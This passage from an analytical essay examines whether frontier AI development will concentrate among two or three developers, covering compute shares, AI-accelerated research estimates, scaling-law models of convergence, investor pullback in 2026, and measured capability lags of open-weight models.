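Epoch AI's own illustration shows slower concentration. If the top two start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years, to around 40% in late 2028, and reaches about 80% within five years. If the world's total grows only 2.5 times a year, their share passes 50% during 2028. Patel's date is possible, but it would require rapid revenue growth, sellers willing to part with their chips, and either slower growth in the world's supply of compute or a much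 larger share of it for the top two.

If the two largest developers held a majority of the world's computing power, the others would still have a lot. On Patel's figures, half of the world's computing power at the end of 2028 would be about ten times the total at the end of 2025. Other developers could still train models far beyond those of 2025, but they couldn't match the budgets of the two largest. The number of leaders would fall much more than the number of developers at most a year or two behind them.

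Once the leading companies use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year. This spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, and Epoch AI considers such increases feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

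### How better models speed up research

Leading developers may also gain from using their own models. AI systems now write much of the code for experiments and increasingly help choose which experiments to run. If these systems help researchers find better methods, the next model improves sooner and is more useful for later research.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the compute needed for a given capability. A developer's effective compute is its compute multiplied by these efficiency gains, so a developer whose methods become twice as efficient can get the benefit of twice the training compute without buying more chips.

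In the autumn of 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI R&D was accelerating at Anthropic and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

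METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

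Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other models. Alternatively, Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, which would matter most for the number of frontier developers. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

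Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if better methods have doubled the pace of overall progress, researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose larger training runs and better methods each normally provide half of progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If methods normally provide two thirds of progress, they have to improve two and a half times as fast.

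Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so speeding up discovery two to three times with the same compute takes four to nine times as much work. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for that, Cotra estimates a speed-up of perhaps ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

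Code output is weaker but more concrete evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculates that if the code is as good and concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

A lasting difference in pace would open large gaps between developers. Suppose a follower is four months behind and keeps progressing at the old pace while the leader moves twice as fast. After a year, the follower would need sixteen months to reach the leader's current level. If the follower's pace doubles too, it could make up the original four months of progress in two. AI-assisted research could therefore reduce or increase the number of leaders, depending on who can use it.

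### How well models choose experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a part of research that coding benchmarks leave out. The eight problems resembled work at frontier developers, such as choosing training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip.

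The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and gave them the same coding agent and limits. They compared 20 AI models with the best human attempt on each problem. Their main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what an expert achieved in 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results vary widely between problems.

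The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, so much of the recent gain comes from reaching good results with less compute.

Jaffe and Sherburn used another model to classify 540 of the submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The human submissions had none either. The best human attempts measured how much results varied by chance and discarded any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. Frontier research rarely has a clear score and uses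 far more than one chip, so the 2.3 figure may overstate how useful the model would be there.

### Whether the gain depends on compute or skill

If the benefit of AI-assisted research comes mainly from skill, it could spread to anyone who can use a good model. An Opus 5.5 attempt on TasteVal cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. A small developer could buy a lot of research judgement at that price.

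But better judgement makes each hour of experiments more productive, and developers with more hours gain more from it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A follower with the same labour as the leader but a tenth of its research compute finds better methods at about 35% of the leader's rate. AI assistance that multiplies both developers' labour by the same amount leaves that ratio unchanged.

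Tadepalli also argues that METR credits too much of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% would attribute about 44% to the AI labour itself, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because experiments use a separate part of the budget. At OpenAI, experiments used more compute in 2024 than final training runs did. If Tadepalli is right, a follower that copied the leaders' use of AI without matching their experiments would get much less than the full benefit.

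AI labour takes compute too. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. When Anthropic earns $50 million from a megawatt that costs $10–15 million, its customers pay roughly three to five times the cost of the compute. A follower that uses Anthropic's models for research pays this markup, while Anthropic pays only the cost of running them. Open-weight models avoid the markup but are less capable.

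Leaders can also use their best models before anyone else can buy them. Dylan Patel said that OpenAI was holding back Astra and that Anthropic had a stronger model it had not released. OpenAI has since released a version of Astra, so such a lead may last only months. But TasteVal's multiplier has been doubling every three months, and if that trend holds in frontier research, a three-month head start would make the leader's experiments twice as efficient. In Greenblatt's model, that would speed up progress by about 37%.

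Public rankings therefore probably understate the gap between leaders and followers, though by an unknown amount. Even people with access to internal data can disagree about how capable the models are. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

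However, Amodei qualified his forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast by saying that AI able to build new models could spread the necessary skills to everyone. Anthropic's redactions give this some support. The company said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which implies that others could use its methods. A model that could work out such methods itself would make them much harder to keep secret.

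Developers could still limit who gets that ability. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused to work on one of TasteVal's eight problems, and a company could train its models to refuse much more, or sell the best ones only to selected customers. An open-weight model with the same ability would remove that control. Its users would still need chips for their experiments and the final training run, so the possibility Amodei raised would mainly increase the number of developers a few months behind the leaders. It would add new leaders only if better methods let a developer reach the frontier with a much smaller compute budget.

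## If scaling slows: why developers may converge or consolidate

The field can narrow to two or three developers only if extra compute keeps improving models, enough chips and electricity are available, and someone keeps paying for them. Any of these conditions could fail on its own. If extra compute starts to improve models less, larger budgets give the leaders less of an advantage, which tends to help followers. If chips or power run short, or investors withdraw, a large budget is still an advantage, but followers find it harder to get one.

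As of late 2026, there is more evidence that funding is scarce than that returns to scale are weakening. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown in capability. But lenders and shareholders became much more cautious about AI during the autumn.

### A developer whose budget never grows

Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers that each start by spending $1,000 on a training run, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. One keeps spending $1,000 on each later model, while the other, the leader, multiplies its budget by 3.57 each year. That figure is the yearly growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022, about fivefold, divided by the 1.4-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar.

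Both developers benefit from the cheaper hardware, and both use the same improvements in methods, which make a given amount of compute 2.8 times as effective each year. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year. The leader's grows 3.57 times faster than that, or 14-fold. Putting these rates into the scaling law gives the gap between their models' errors after t years:

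gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The 0.85 is the reducible error of a model trained with 10^20 FLOP.

| Years | Leader's budget | Reducible error, fixed budget | Reducible error, leader | Gap | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 | 6 |
| 3.34 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 | 19 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 29 |
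| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 58 |

The gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years it is below 0.09, although the leader is spending 336,000 times as much as the other developer. By then the leader has removed nearly all the error that compute can remove. The other developer still spends $1,000, but cheaper chips and better methods have given it about 860,000 times its original effective compute.

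The starting budget changes the size of the gap but not when it is widest. If a developer stayed at GPT-4's training budget, the gap would also be widest after 3.3 years, but it would be only about 0.03.

The last column shows how long ago the leader had a model as good as the fixed-budget developer's latest one, and this lag never shrinks. The fixed-budget developer needs a year to make the progress that the leader makes in about six months. After a decade it is nearly five years behind, even though the two models' errors are close by then. Anyone counting the developers within six months of the leader would drop it after about a year and never add it back.

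The results also depend on the exponent. With the older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the formula puts the peak at about nine years (Gundlach and colleagues say about ten). The gap therefore both opens and closes later when returns diminish more sharply.

Gundlach and colleagues also ask what happens if the leader's budget stops growing after five years, perhaps because energy or training data runs out. They find little effect on the gap. With their constants, the gap after ten years would be 0.064 instead of 0.088. The lag would stop growing at 56 months, the time shared progress takes to make up for a 580-fold difference in budgets. A follower has to spend more to get closer than that. If the leader's budget stayed flat, a developer that started with a tenth of that budget and doubled its own every year would match the leader's spending in 3.3 years.

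Their own data gives the theory limited support. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, they found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had quickly closed most of the gap with the best models. But a model that is cheap to use may have been expensive to train. When they used model size as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or even growing. This fits their formula, in which the gap for models of that size peaks around 2027, but it doesn't yet show convergence.

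The formula also describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning.

### Test scores and task length

A year later, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson corrected the general conclusion in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, written with Alex Fogelson and Zachary Brown. They prove that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures capability. Their theorems cover any measure that changes smoothly and never falls as compute increases, and again assume that both developers' effective compute grows exponentially, with the leader's growing faster.

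If the measure of performance has a limit, the gap between two developers always closes eventually, because both approach that limit. Exam scores have a maximum, for example, and prediction error can't fall below a certain minimum.

If the measure has no ceiling, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The theorem also requires the measure to grow reasonably steadily, which excludes measures that keep alternating between fast and slow growth.) One logarithm turns exponential growth into linear growth. In the $1,000 example, the logarithm of the leader's effective compute grows 1.93 times as fast as the follower's. A second logarithm turns that ratio into a constant difference of about 0.66, so the leader keeps a fixed lead on log log C. On any measure that grows faster than log log C, the lead widens without limit.

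Very few useful measures grow more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. With base-10 logarithms, log log C rises from 1 to 2 as compute rises from 10^10 to 10^100 FLOP. In practice, gaps between developers close only on measures that have a ceiling.

The same gaps close if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially. A moderate slowdown in spending therefore delays convergence but doesn't change which gaps eventually close.

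Unlike a test score, the length of task a model can complete has no ceiling, so the gap between two developers can widen on task length while it narrows on tests. Suppose a model fails each step of a task with probability ε, and a single failure ruins the whole task. The longest task it can complete half the time then has about 0.69/ε steps. If the leader fails 1% of steps and a follower fails 2%, they score 99 and 98 on a test of single steps and can complete tasks of about 69 and 34 steps. If some years later the leader fails 0.01% of steps and the follower 0.1%, their test scores are less than a tenth of a point apart, but the leader can complete tasks of about 6,900 steps and the follower only 690.

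The $1,000 example shows the same pattern if failures per step fall in proportion to the reducible error. The leader can complete tasks 1.9 times as long as the follower can when the error gap is widest, and seven times as long after ten years, when that gap has more than halved.

The right measure depends on what people want from a model. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so she will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest project possible and will keep paying for the leader's model. Chess provides an example of both cases. More compute still produces stronger chess programs, but a cheap phone is enough to beat a human champion.

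The number of competitive developers may therefore differ between markets. Many could offer translation or routine customer service so good that buyers wouldn't notice further improvement, while only a few could offer an agent that can run a research project for months.

Test scores can also make it look as if scaling has slowed when it hasn't. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to MMLU-Pro results and concluded that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only one or two percentage points. The curve levels off near 95%, so it would show diminishing returns even if models were improving rapidly on tasks the test doesn't cover.

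### Why followers may not catch up

The fixed-budget developer catches up only because it gets every new method as soon as the leader does. If the leader kept all its methods secret, the follower would gain only from cheaper hardware, and its effective compute would grow 1.4-fold a year. With the same constants, the gap would peak at 0.55 instead of 0.20 and take more than forty years to fall to 0.09. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the gap would still close eventually as long as some progress is shared. Complete secrecy is an extreme case, because followers can read published research and study open-weight models, but even partial secrecy could delay convergence for longer than most companies can wait.

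Published methods may also help large developers more than small ones. Fogelson and colleagues cite earlier work by Gundlach and others, which found that much algorithmic progress depends on scale, with new methods saving a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs. For example, if a hypothetical method in effect raised everyone's compute to the power 1.1, a thousandfold advantage would become a two-thousandfold one. Fogelson and colleagues treat this as if the leader's budget were growing faster. On measures with a ceiling, the gap between developers still closes, but later.

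Some prizes go only to the best model. If a government gives its whole contract to the top scorer, a developer that comes second by a tenth of a point earns nothing. The theorems don't cover such prizes, because the reward depends on how a model compares with its rivals and not just on its own ability. But when two models are nearly equal and the test is imprecise, each wins about half the time, so their expected rewards still converge. Sales of AI services seem to fall between winner-take-all prizes and rewards based only on a model's own ability, since spending on these services has been much more concentrated than ability.

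Slow convergence is a problem even if none of these objections applies. Every gap that eventually closes widens first, and the follower has to stay in business in the meantime. With the older scaling exponent, the follower would fall further behind for nine years before it started to catch up.

Weaker returns can make room for more developers much sooner if they lead the largest developers to spend less. In Sutton's model, if weaker returns raised β, which measures how steeply cost rises with quality, from 4 to 10, the market would have room for six firms instead of three. But if models became so similar that they were a commodity, as Narayanan and Kapur expect, developers might not recover even their smaller training budgets.

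### When chips or power run short

A shortage limits the leaders too, but companies that own data centres can keep using what they have. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in December 2025 that three companies control two thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Developers with long contracts, such as Anthropic's with Amazon, have the next most secure access. Everyone else has to bid for the remaining capacity against leaders that earn more from each megawatt. Start-ups and universities that rent chips at current prices would probably lose access first, unless governments reserved some capacity for them.

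Higher prices also raise the cost of entry. If scarce chips doubled the fixed cost to $20 billion, the $200 billion market that had room for four firms would have room for only three.

Political limits on construction have a similar effect. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reported that voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on data centres in the November 2026 US elections. A moratorium stops a newcomer from building its first site, but a large developer can still put newer chips into its existing sites.

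A shortage can also leave followers more months behind without widening the gap in capability. Suppose a follower uses the same methods as the leader but has a tenth of the compute. While both developers' effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the follower is 10.5 months behind. If compute stopped growing for several years and only methods improved, by 2.8-fold a year, the same disadvantage would put the follower 27 months behind. The leader would have passed the follower's current level much longer ago because progress had slowed for everyone. The number of developers within a year of the leaders could therefore fall even if the gap in capability stayed the same.

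The follower would catch up only if it could get chips that the leaders couldn't. A Chinese developer might manage this with domestic chips, since American export controls already divide the market, but China's share of the world's compute is small.

### When investors withdraw

Events in the autumn of 2026 partly showed who loses funding first. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November. Doubts about AI were smaller than this fall suggests, because Nvidia was also dealing with a scandal and a reported investigation of its accounting. It had just raised its revenue forecast, and Bomey describes demand for its chips as runaway. But its shares fell another 7% on 25 November (ABC News,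 *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%*, 2026).

Lenders became most cautious about neoclouds, young companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. In *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders*, Weber, Sriram and Renbarger (2026) reported in October that rising interest rates were hitting neoclouds hard. They also noted that one company's data showed businesses' spending on tokens levelling out, which could matter more in the long run than interest rates. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* discussed how many of these companies the market could support.

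About 96% of the debt of CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, carries an interest rate of 7%, because most of the customers whose contracts support it have top credit ratings, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*. Buyers of its ordinary bonds, which have no such support, want 15% to 16%. A neocloud can thus still borrow cheaply to build for a company like Microsoft, but not for a start-up that may not survive. The shortage of credit would therefore affect developers without their own data centres even if they had no debt.

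Anthropic, by contrast, could still raise money during the sell-off. On 19 November it completed the largest share offering in history. Its shares fell 8.5% the next day but closed at $88.91, above the offering price of $83. Without Anthropic's tens of billions of dollars in revenue, a developer that investors value mainly for its prospects might not have been able to sell shares in a falling market.

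The large technology companies are in the safest position. Fortune (2026) notes that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon paid for much of the boom out of profits, while investors expected OpenAI and Anthropic to raise money from share offerings or Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds. This difference may be shrinking. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee in June that the industry had long relied on the revenues of large technology companies but was increasingly using complex and opaque forms of finance.

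Of the three companies that led the Intelligence Index in November 2026, only Google has large profits from other businesses that could fund its AI work. A short sell-off would mostly hurt smaller followers, but a long one could force one of the leaders out.

### Wheeler's argument that a bust favours the largest firms

If developers run out of money, dominant firms may absorb them. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the American railroads could have this effect unless regulators act first. In January, Brookings (2026) had published a related argument that Big Tech companies were trying to become "Big AI" by shutting out competitors.

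Railroads are a reasonable precedent for consolidation. Investment in them reached nearly 5% of American output in the early 1870s, according to Fortune, and the industry went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. After the financial panic of 1873, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, the banker J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt lines into the Southern Railway, and other financiers assembled networks in the west and north. By the early 1900s, seven groups controlled two thirds of the country's track.

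The comparison with railroads is weaker for what a buyer gets. Track bought from a bankrupt railroad stayed useful for decades, and few competitors could build another line along the same route. AI chips become outdated much faster. If new chips deliver 30% more computing power per dollar each year, a dollar buys 3.7 times as much after five years. A developer that bought a failed rival would gain a few years of extra compute, along with the rival's staff and customers, who are probably worth more in the long run but can leave.

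Busts have also removed leading firms. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* points out that rivals quickly replaced many of the early leaders in railways, the telegraph and the telephone. It adds that it would be "a miracle" if all of today's largest technology firms and AI start-ups still existed in a decade or so. This is compatible with Wheeler's warning, because an industry can replace its leaders and still end up with fewer leading firms.

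Wheeler's argument applies best to companies that could afford to buy a frontier developer when credit is scarce. Only a few could, and several of them already supply or invest in the likely sellers. If Amazon bought Anthropic, for example, the number of leading models would stay the same, but one fewer independent company could afford to build them. If Google bought Anthropic and merged the two research programmes, the number of leading models would fall too.

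A bust could also help followers. Failed neoclouds would have to sell or rent out their chips cheaply, which would lower the cost of training for anyone who still had money. Princeton CITP suggests that research on open-weight models could play the role that leftover infrastructure played after earlier bubbles, though it says regulators would need to support that research. These gains would mainly increase the number of developers a year or two behind the leaders, because the largest companies could buy the cheap chips too.

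### Which slowdowns raise the number

The effect of each slowdown also depends on which developers one counts.

| Slowdown | Leaders | Developers within a year of the leaders | Organisations that could afford to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute buys less capability | More on test scores if prices still cover costs; little change on task length | More, once leaders stop raising their budgets | More |
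| Chips or power run short | The same or fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Investors withdraw | The same at first; fewer in a long bust | Fewer at first; some recovery if chips become cheap | Fewer, mainly companies with other profits |

Of these slowdowns, only weaker returns to compute are likely to raise the number of leaders, but they might also reduce funding. Investors have lent money because they expect better models to bring in more revenue. If models stopped improving, many investors would withdraw, and followers could run out of money before they caught up.

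In the "Plateau" scenario of *The future of AI*, published by the European think tank CFG, models stop improving much by late 2026 and funding for data centres dries up. One company tries a final, much larger training run, and in one version of the story the result disappoints everyone. Share prices collapse, start-ups close or turn to consulting, and only the biggest companies remain secure. Fewer organisations build frontier models, but more people and organisations use AI than before, because small open models are cheap, nearly equivalent to frontier ones and good enough for most purposes.

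The plateau hasn't happened on CFG's schedule. Instead, lenders had pulled back by late 2026 while the leaders' models were still improving quickly. This is worse for followers than a plateau, because they have less money to spend while the leaders' larger budgets still buy better models.

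## How far behind the leaders other developers are

Many followers are short of money, but the best of them are only months behind the leaders. Researchers usually express this gap as a capability lag, the time it takes another developer to match a level of capability after the leaders reach it. Estimates from 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months, largely because they are based on tests of different skills.

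### Measured lags

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after a publicly available closed model first reached a given score an open-weight model matched it. It uses scores from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

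A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower's next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Lags at release show no clear trend, as Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Epoch AI's average lag of 4 months on its general index is similar, but some skills take longer to match. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks in October 2026 and about 7 months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

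The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. But one would expect a longer lag on longer tasks if small differences in reliability add up over many steps.

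The lag can look much shorter on tests that developers choose themselves. DeepSeek's figures put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the leaders in April 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the lag at about eight months, using nine tests that it had committed to in advance. DeepSeek's model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on mathematics contests, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

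Estimates for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, vary just as widely. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind based on its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and coding was one of Kimi K3's strengths.

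Kimi K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks than the best American models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never turned one into an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while the best models did so 20 times on average.

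Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills, and the cyber results gave little reason to think he was wrong. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out that Kimi K3 rivalled the leaders on key benchmarks only ten weeks after his claim, but those benchmarks mostly tested other skills.

### What a few months mean in capability

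In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to comparing all models on one set of benchmarks. People design a benchmark to distinguish between the models available at the time, and developers then train towards it until all their models score near the top. A follower's model tested late in this cycle looks closer to the leader's than it is.

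Cloutier and colleagues therefore divide the history of language models into the eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. Each era began when a leading developer jumped ahead, and the gap closed as others learned how to do the same. On benchmarks suited to each era, open models matched the era's first closed model in half the time this had taken in the era before. This is good evidence that copying has become faster, but it is weaker evidence of how far open models are behind the current leader, which has usually improved a good deal since the era began. The next jump could also reopen the gap.

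The same lag in months is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of task the best models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a developer four months behind the leader is 1.11 doublings behind, so its best model could complete tasks 2^(−1.11) ≈ 0.46 times as long. If the leader's best model could complete 20-hour tasks half the time, the follower's would have the same success rate on tasks of about nine hours. The table compares this pace with a slower one.

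| Lag | Example | Follower's task length as a share of the leader's, doubling every 3.6 months | The same, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 56% | 74% |
| 4 months | Open-weight average on Epoch AI's index | 46% | 67% |
| 6 months | Amazon Ergo | 31% | 55% |
| 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 45% |

A four-month lag at the faster pace is about the same capability gap as an eight-month lag at the slower pace. The fall in AISI's figures since 2025 may therefore partly reflect faster progress by the leaders. The table also assumes that followers are no further behind on long tasks than on general tests, but AISI's network result suggests they may be further behind on long tasks.

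### Why cheaper training does not remove the lead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more organisations can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any budget buys a better model each year. This includes the largest budgets, so by the time a follower reaches the leader's old level, the leader usually has a better model.

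A new capability therefore appears first at the developers that spend the most, and for a while they may be the only ones that have it. It then spreads to companies with moderate budgets and eventually to academics and individuals. The leaders lose their advantage only where better performance stops being useful. For example, software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a larger budget could add almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant and that everyone gets new methods at once, much like the fixed-budget model of Gundlach and colleagues.

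These effects alone would leave many followers further behind than they are. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. At the 14-fold yearly growth in Gundlach and colleagues' example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be 10.5 months behind. A developer eight months behind would have 5.8 times less effective compute than the leader, and one four months behind would have 2.4 times less. To be only four to eight months behind with a tenth of the compute, a developer would have to get roughly two to four times as much from each unit of compute as the leader does. Part of this apparent advantage could come from underestimating the lags, because the leaders' best models may be private.

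### How much performance comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the sources of performance in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's MMLU-Pro score to its training compute, release period and developer. The release period captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures the "secret sauce", methods or data that help one developer and not the others.

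Compute explains 32% of the differences in score across all the models. Company methods explain 14–34% and shared progress 3–10%, depending on which models are included. Another 32–47% comes from differences between individual models, which can be large even within one company.

Compute matters much more at the frontier than below it. Mertens and colleagues attribute 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the top model in the last period they studied, to compute, compared with 77% for the top model in the first period. Between those two models, training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, while shared progress made each unit of compute only 7.5 times as effective. Methods made a bigger difference below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company methods contributed about equally to that fall.

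Better methods have thus mostly reduced the compute needed to reach old levels of performance, while new levels have mostly required more compute. However, the data end before much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning, and they come mainly from a test with a maximum score. Mertens and colleagues also count the use of "teacher models" as part of a company's secret sauce. A follower that trains on a leader's answers can look efficient because the leader has already done much of the computation behind them.

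### Learning from the leaders

Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the output of the leaders' models. It doubts that small developers invent methods faster than the leaders, who can run more experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs.

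Methods spread quickly through publications, gossip and researchers who change jobs. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers built their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But leaders also read followers' papers and hire their staff. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day it came out would still need time for its own training run. If the run took three months, as Epoch AI supposes, copying methods alone could not bring the lag below three months.

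Training on another model's answers, known as distillation, can be faster because it needs relatively little data. Developers have transferred much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to other models with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. That would be enough to explain the extra efficiency implied by the measured lags. Distillation works less well for small models. On a mathematics contest where R1 scored 80%, a distilled model using nearly as many parameters per token scored 73%, and a much smaller one scored 29%.

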